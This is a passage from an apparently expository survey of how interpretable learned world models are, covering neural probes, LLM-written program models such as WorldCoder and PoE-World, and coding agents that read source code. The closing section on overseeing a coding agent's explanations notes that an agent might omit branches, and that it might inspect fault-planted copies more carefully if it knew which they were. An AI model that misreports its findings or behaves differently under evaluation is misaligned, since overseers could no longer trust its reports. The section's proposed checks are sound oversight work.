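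### Whether analysis can make a network decomposable

Some researchers try to explain a network's internal calculations after training. The best argument that such explanations can make a network decomposable is that Lipton's definition requires each part to have an intuitive explanation but does not say when somebody has to find it. A list of variable names can make a decision tree with unnamed variables decomposable without changing the tree. If an analyst found a correct explanation for every part of a network, it would be inconsistent not to call that network decomposable too. The close match between messages and forces shows that training can produce meaningful parts that nobody labelled.

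Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) come closer to a full explanation in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*. They trained 475 small transformers to sort six or eight numbers by swapping adjacent numbers. Each transformer was a policy that chose the next swap, so the "world model" of the title is a representation inside the policy, not a separate transition model.

The researchers found two patterns in the networks that sorted well. Internal values called attention weights roughly followed the order of the numbers, and the networks tended to swap the neighbours whose weights differed most. Larger networks often followed these patterns more closely, even after extra size had stopped improving their sorting. A larger network may therefore be easier to explain, though it takes longer to simulate.

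However, the explanation, though readable, is incomplete. In the accurate networks, the rule of picking the largest difference predicted the chosen swap 76% to 77% of the time. Six numbers in random order need seven or eight swaps on average. If the rule's errors were independent, at 76.2% per swap it would predict eight swaps in a row only about 11% of the time. Bhalla and colleagues describe the two patterns together as a hypothesis about how the networks sort.

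Another common method is to train a decoder, or probe, to recover known variables from a model's internal state. Schmidt and colleagues did this with world2vec. The decoder recovered 97.7% of the variation in the pendulum's state and 79.8% in CartPole's from the better-performing version. It recovered only 38.9% in CartPole from the other version, although that model's predictions one second ahead explained 88.9% of the variation in its own codes. A model can therefore predict its codes well even if a decoder can recover little of the physical state from them.

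A successful decoder would not settle the question either, because the decoder in this experiment was itself a neural network and could translate a code into a position without showing a person how the code represents it. The transition model may also ignore information that the decoder finds. To test this in a coffee robot, an engineer could change the part of the code that seems to record "the robot has coffee" from yes to no. If the predicted chance of a successful delivery stayed at 0.9, the model would be getting that information from somewhere else.

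Whether a complete analysis could ever justify calling a network fully decomposable depends on the definition. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require that people can understand the parts without further tools, so a network that people can understand only by using a probe does not qualify. Under Lipton's definition, a network could qualify if the explanation covered every input, parameter and calculation. None of these analyses does that, so they support at most the label "partially decomposable", and only for networks with parts whose roles the analysis has confirmed. If the agent keeps learning, an engineer has to confirm those roles again after each round of training.

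## Applying the tests to transition models written as programs

A neural transition model stores what it has learned in unnamed numbers, while a program can store the same knowledge in named variables and functions. Large language models can now write such programs from an agent's recorded experience. People can read many of these programs, but nobody can fully explain how the language model wrote them.

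### Writing a program from recorded steps

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that learns its transition model in a loop:

1. The agent takes at least ten random actions and records each state, action, reward and next state.
2. A language model, GPT-4, receives a sample of these records and writes one Python function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward.
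3. The system runs the functions on every recorded step.
4. If a prediction is wrong, the language model receives its own program with the failed examples and corrects the code.
5. A planner uses the program to choose actions. If a new outcome contradicts the program, the system returns to step 4.

The system keeps several versions of the program. It is more likely to revise those that already explain most of the records, but it also tries ones it has rarely revised.

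Suppose the coffee robot's deliveries never failed. The language model might first write this:

```python
def deliver(state):
    if state.robot_has_coffee:
        state.user_has_coffee = True
        state.robot_has_coffee = False
    return state
```

If the robot once tried to deliver at the café and nothing changed, the program fails on that record. The language model then receives the failed example and can add `and state.in_office` to the condition.

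WorldCoder also requires the program to be optimistic: the planner must be able to find a sequence of actions that the program predicts will reach the goal. For example, an agent that needs a key to open a door but has not found it yet may write a program that predicts a reward for touching the key. That reward does not exist, but looking for it brings the agent closer to opening the door.

In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built its model over the first 50 actions and could use it on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Tang and colleagues think the language model almost certainly already contained knowledge of Sokoban, but an agent that used a language model to choose each move solved only 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned a modified version with teleportation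 gates that stop working when a box blocks them. Calls to the language model cost about $15, and the agent could then plan without further calls.

The largest programs had more than 250 lines. One of them modelled AlfWorld, a simulated household where the agent first needed about 20 exploratory steps to earn a reward. In later episodes the agent made small corrections to the program, such as adding that the robot cannot take an object out of a closed container.

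An evaluator should check which component is the program, because systems with similar names can have different designs. *Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts WorldCoder with WebDreamer, in which the language model itself predicts what each action will do. *Code World Model* (2026) mentions a language model that the FAIR CodeGen Team trained to simulate running Python code. A neural network makes the predictions in both WebDreamer and the FAIR model.

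### Chance and larger games

WorldCoder assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. If the coffee robot's log contains 18 successful deliveries and two spills after the same action in the same state, no program that makes this assumption can fit all 20 records, however often the language model revises it.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, handle random outcomes by adding an imaginary player called "chance". After "deliver", chance could choose success with probability 0.9 or a spill with probability 0.1. Each choice would change the user's and the robot's variables together, which would avoid the error that multiplying probabilities from separate trees can cause.

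The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten games and five recorded matches of each. They turned every recorded step into automatic tests and asked the language model to revise its program until it passed them all or the budget ran out. For the five games without hidden information, it produced correct programs. The other five were harder, even though the training records revealed the hidden cards or values:

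| Game | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new steps | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of war | 100% | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 500 |

The figures for gin rummy in the paper's text are slightly higher, at 84% and 79%. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's complicated, multi-stage scoring. They invented Quadranto and Hand of war for the experiment, so the language model could not have remembered code for those games. But they gave it the rules in words, so the results partly measure translating rules into code rather than learning from experience.

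The program for Bargaining passed every training test but made mistakes on new steps. If those mistakes were independent, it would predict ten steps in a row correctly about 84% of the time. Even so, an agent that planned with these programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a similar result for Connect Four. A planner using a fully accurate program beat the language model that had written the program by 29 games to 1.

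For video games, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones. One might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The model combines their predictions for each attribute of each object:

P(next value) ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …

Here p₁ is the probability that the first program assigns to a value, w₁ is that program's weight, and ∝ means the model scales the results to add up to 1. A program has no effect when its condition does not hold. After fitting the weights to the data, the system deletes programs with very low weights.

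Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to cross platforms and avoid a skull to reach a key. The system learned from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames per game and up to 3,000 steps of its own play. It received lists of the objects on the screen rather than raw images. Another program produced these lists, and the researchers had to fix that program by hand for each game.

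PoE-World was the only method tested that reached the key, both in the original game and in a rearranged version. It predicted the whole next observation correctly in 31% of random test frames from the original, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. For single attributes of moving objects, the figures were 76% and 58%. In Pong, PoE-World lost by an average of 12 points, while a model-free method won by 17 after 20 million steps.

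Adding rules that exclude physically impossible scenes raised the number of successful plans in Montezuma's Revenge from two to five out of nine, but average accuracy on random frames rose only from 30% to 31%. Average accuracy can therefore miss errors that greatly affect planning.

Later systems apply the same loop to environments that give the agent less information. *Mind-Studio* (2026) writes several programs for partially observable games, then chooses the one that best predicts held-out steps. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) tests an agent on games whose rules it has to discover. The agent writes a Python model, checks it against past observations, simplifies it and plans with it. It completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and eight with GPT-5.4. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026)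 points out that the benchmark's designers consider the public games easier than the private ones.

### Checking what the names mean

Programs have an advantage in the decomposability test because programmers, and language models trained on their work, usually give variables and functions meaningful names. In WorldCoder, a door has fields for its position and whether it is open or locked. A person can check each of these in the game and read a rule such as "a locked door stays shut" from the code.

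But a name does not affect what a program calculates. If somebody renamed `in_office` to `is_raining` throughout the coffee robot's program and its records, every prediction would stay the same and every test would still pass. Some names also come from the designers rather than the language model. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires each game program to have functions with fixed names, such as `get_legal_actions`, but a function with that name may still return an illegal move.

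The problem is greater when a variable represents something the agent never observes. Lehrach and colleagues also trained programs without revealing the hidden cards, so their tests could check only whether the program's guesses about hidden events reproduced what the player had seen. A program could pass even if its variable `opponent_hand` did not contain the opponent's actual cards. In Bargaining, the guesses passed every training test but only 67% of the tests on new games.

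Parts of a program may also have no basis in the data. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that WorldCoder's models of Montezuma's Revenge sometimes included an ability to fire bullets, which the game does not have. WorldCoder's optimism can also add imaginary rewards. An evaluator can look for such code with a coverage tool, which lists the lines that ran while the program reproduced the records. The records do not support any line that never ran.

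In PoE-World, each small program is easy to read, but its effect depends on the others. Suppose one program predicts that a delivery in the office succeeds, and another predicts that it fails if the robot is wet. Each gives its prediction a probability of 0.99. If their weights are 0.641 and 0.506 respectively, the model predicts success 95% of the time when the robot is dry and 65% when it is wet. Someone who read only the second program would think that a wet robot almost always fails.

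The weights have no plain meaning by themselves, so the model is only partially decomposable in Lipton's sense. PoE-World also assumes that, given what has happened so far, attributes change independently of one another, so it can make the same error as the factored trees.

### Length, loops and branches

At five seconds per line, a person could read WorldCoder's 250-line program for AlfWorld in about 21 minutes. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines and would take over five and a half hours. WorldCoder's model of the same game is much closer to simulatable, with fewer than 100 lines that would take about eight minutes to read, but it is much less useful because it predicts that the player can fly around the map.

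A tester should count the lines that actually run during a prediction, including repetitions, because the length of the file does not determine how much work the prediction takes. If a 250-line program has a separate 20-line function for each action, a person can ignore the functions for the other actions. A two-line loop that compares every pair of 20 objects makes 190 comparisons, which would take a person almost 16 minutes. In PoE-World, a person has to check the condition of every small program to see which ones apply. Checking 400 programs would take 33 minutes, and the person would then still have to combine the probabilities.

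Branches make it harder to check the whole model. A function with ten separate `if` statements in a row can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. A function with the same number of lines whose ten conditions exclude one another has at most 11 paths, including the one where none of the conditions holds.

Tang and colleagues describe their Sokoban program as human-understandable, which is plausible for a programmer. They measured how many levels the agent solved and what it cost, but did not test whether anyone could predict the program's output. Someone who does not know Python might find even the short `deliver` function difficult.

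### A readable program from an opaque learner

The language model that writes the program is a large neural network, so these systems fail the test for algorithmic transparency in the learner sense. The loop around it is easy to describe but is not guaranteed to succeed. For gin rummy, it used all 500 calls without finding a program that passed the tests. The result is also not unique, because the process is random. Lehrach and colleagues therefore generated the programs for each game five times and rejected bad ones automatically. With an older language model, the number of completed games fell from 15 to eight, so success depends heavily on the language model, which nobody can analyse.

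Tang and colleagues do prove a bound on how many actions WorldCoder needs to reach its goal for the first time:

maximum number of actions = D × (K + 1)

D is the greatest distance between two states, measured in actions. A record adds information to a set if some program could explain all the other records in the set and still get that one wrong. K is the size of the largest set in which every record adds information. Each time its plan fails, the agent finds a record that adds information to those it already has, and this can happen at most K times.

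The bound assumes that the language model always finds an optimistic program that fits the records, which is the step without a guarantee. It is also loose for a general language such as Python. In a deterministic version of the coffee robot, a Python program could contain any table of next states, so each of the 256 state-action pairs could add information. If no state is more than five actions from another, the bound is 5 × 257 = 1,285 actions. WorldCoder usually needs far fewer, probably because the language model tends to write sensible rules rather than arbitrary tables, but the proof does not use this tendency. The bound also covers only reaching the goal, so parts of the program that the agent did not need may still be wrong.

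Researchers understand PoE-World's weight fitting much better than the step where a language model writes its small programs. Once the programs are fixed, the fit to the data is a concave function of the weights, so training can't get stuck at a merely local maximum. An engineer can therefore trust the weights to be the best for those programs without knowing why the language model wrote them.

A short Python program written by a language model is a real case of a readable model from an opaque learner, like the invented example of the trolley formula found by random search. In the nested scheme of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, every simulatable model is also algorithmically transparent. Any simulatable program that a language model writes fits this scheme only if algorithmic transparency is judged on the program itself, because the language model that produced it is opaque.

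The origin of a program matters if the agent keeps rewriting its model, though it may not matter for a finished, well-tested program, just as a mathematical proof can be valid whoever found it. *Schema* (2026) reduces this problem by leaving the language model unchanged and storing all new knowledge in the program. People can then inspect each revision, but they still cannot predict which lines will change next.

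### Giving a coding agent the source code

Coding agents, which are language models that can open files, write code and run it, may soon outnumber people as readers of these programs. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "readable world model" for a model that such agents can examine and reason about. Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave an agent the environment's own source code, so their experiments do not show that an agent can learn such a model.

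The agent was Codex with GPT-6 Astra. It read the source code, wrote a program that chooses actions, and improved that program with feedback from trial runs or with recorded data. The finished program received the same observations as policies trained by reinforcement learning and could no longer consult the source code or the language model.

The trial-run experiments covered 16 tasks, including StarCraft battles, grid mazes and walking robots. The coding agent's policies beat the model-free methods in 15 of them. In one maze with a locked door, the agent reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 steps, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. With recorded data alone, its policies did best on average in two kinds of maze and a simulated kitchen, but worse than the best conventional methods at tasks requiring precise control of legs or a robotic hand.

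To measure the value of the source code, Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks with an agent that had only task descriptions and public documentation. Access to the code improved the average score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. They made the same comparison for the kitchen with recorded data. These are some of the results:

| Task and measure | Without source code | With source code |
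|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9: wins | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| Two-legged walker: return | 236 | 296 |
| Lunar lander with wind: return | 281 | 278 |
| Kitchen, few complete examples: all four tasks done | 3.0% | 92.3% |

Both versions of the agent solved every maze, so the source code cannot explain their success there. In one maze, though, it cut the average route from 34.4 actions to 28.4, because the agent learned from the code that each inner wall has a single opening and used this to infer walls it had not seen.

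The large difference in the kitchen does not show how useful a readable transition model is by itself, because the source code also contained the reward function and the rules for completing each task, and the agent received notes with the positions of objects. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent used the completion rules to work out which recorded actions had moved which object. An experiment that revealed only the transition function would measure its effect separately.

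The failures suggest that an agent can read a model without working out all its consequences. In one experiment, the agent could revise its policy once after a change to how far the StarCraft units could see, using the source code without running it. When the eight marines could see further, the original policy won 97.7% of battles and the revised one only 71.3%. In another experiment, the agent adapted its policy to a battle of 27 marines against 30 and won no battles. In the mazes, however, the same kind of revision restored almost perfect results.

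### When only an agent can work through the model

"Simulatable for a coding agent" is a much weaker claim than "simulatable for an engineer", because the agent can run the program. If running it counted, every model on a computer would pass, including DreamerV3 with its 17 million parameters. In a fair test, the agent would receive the code and have to predict its output without running anything, within a limit on time or on the amount of text it may produce.

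Suppose the coffee robot now serves a large building and its transition model has 4,000 lines. The office manager cannot work through them, so a coding agent reads the program and explains it. For the manager, this is a post-hoc explanation, which may be plausible but wrong.

Even when a dangerous rule is hard to find in 4,000 lines, it can be easy to confirm, an advantage the manager would not have with a neural transition model. If the agent reports that the robot may enter a lift while someone is leaving it, the agent can also name the three lines responsible and give a state in which this happens. An engineer can read those lines and run the program from that state in a minute. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes it as an advantage of programs that people can inspect, replay and verify them separately from the language model that wrote them.

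An agent's report that no state leads to an accident is harder to check, because a single example cannot confirm it. A script can try every action in all 64 states of the small coffee robot, and could do the same for a million states. With 100 yes/no variables, there are about 10³⁰ states, which is too many to try, so the manager would need a mathematical proof or would have to trust the agent.

The agent may also leave something out. Its summary could omit the branch about umbrellas and still contain only true sentences. If the same language model wrote the program and explains it, the program and the explanation may contain the same mistake. For example, a model that invented a rule about bullets because many games have them might not flag that rule when it reads the code.

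An overseer can check the agent's account in several ways:

- Choose states that the agent did not suggest, ask what its explanation predicts for them, and run the program to compare.
- Ask which lines support each claim, change those lines in a copy, and see whether the predictions change as the explanation implies.
- Hide known faults in copies of the program and count how many the agent reports. If it misses one fault in ten, 29 hidden faults will reveal at least one miss with 95% probability.
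- Have a different language model look for mistakes in the explanation, and let a person or a script settle any disagreement.

The hidden faults have to resemble real ones. An agent that finds every misspelled variable may still miss a plausible but false rule, such as the rule that an umbrella makes the robot wet. The agent should also not know which copies contain faults, since it might read those more carefully.

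All these checks compare the explanation with the program. Checking whether the program matches the building requires separate measurements, such as timing how long the lift doors stay open. If the program predicts ten seconds and the doors close after five, the robot will get stuck even if the agent describes the program perfectly.
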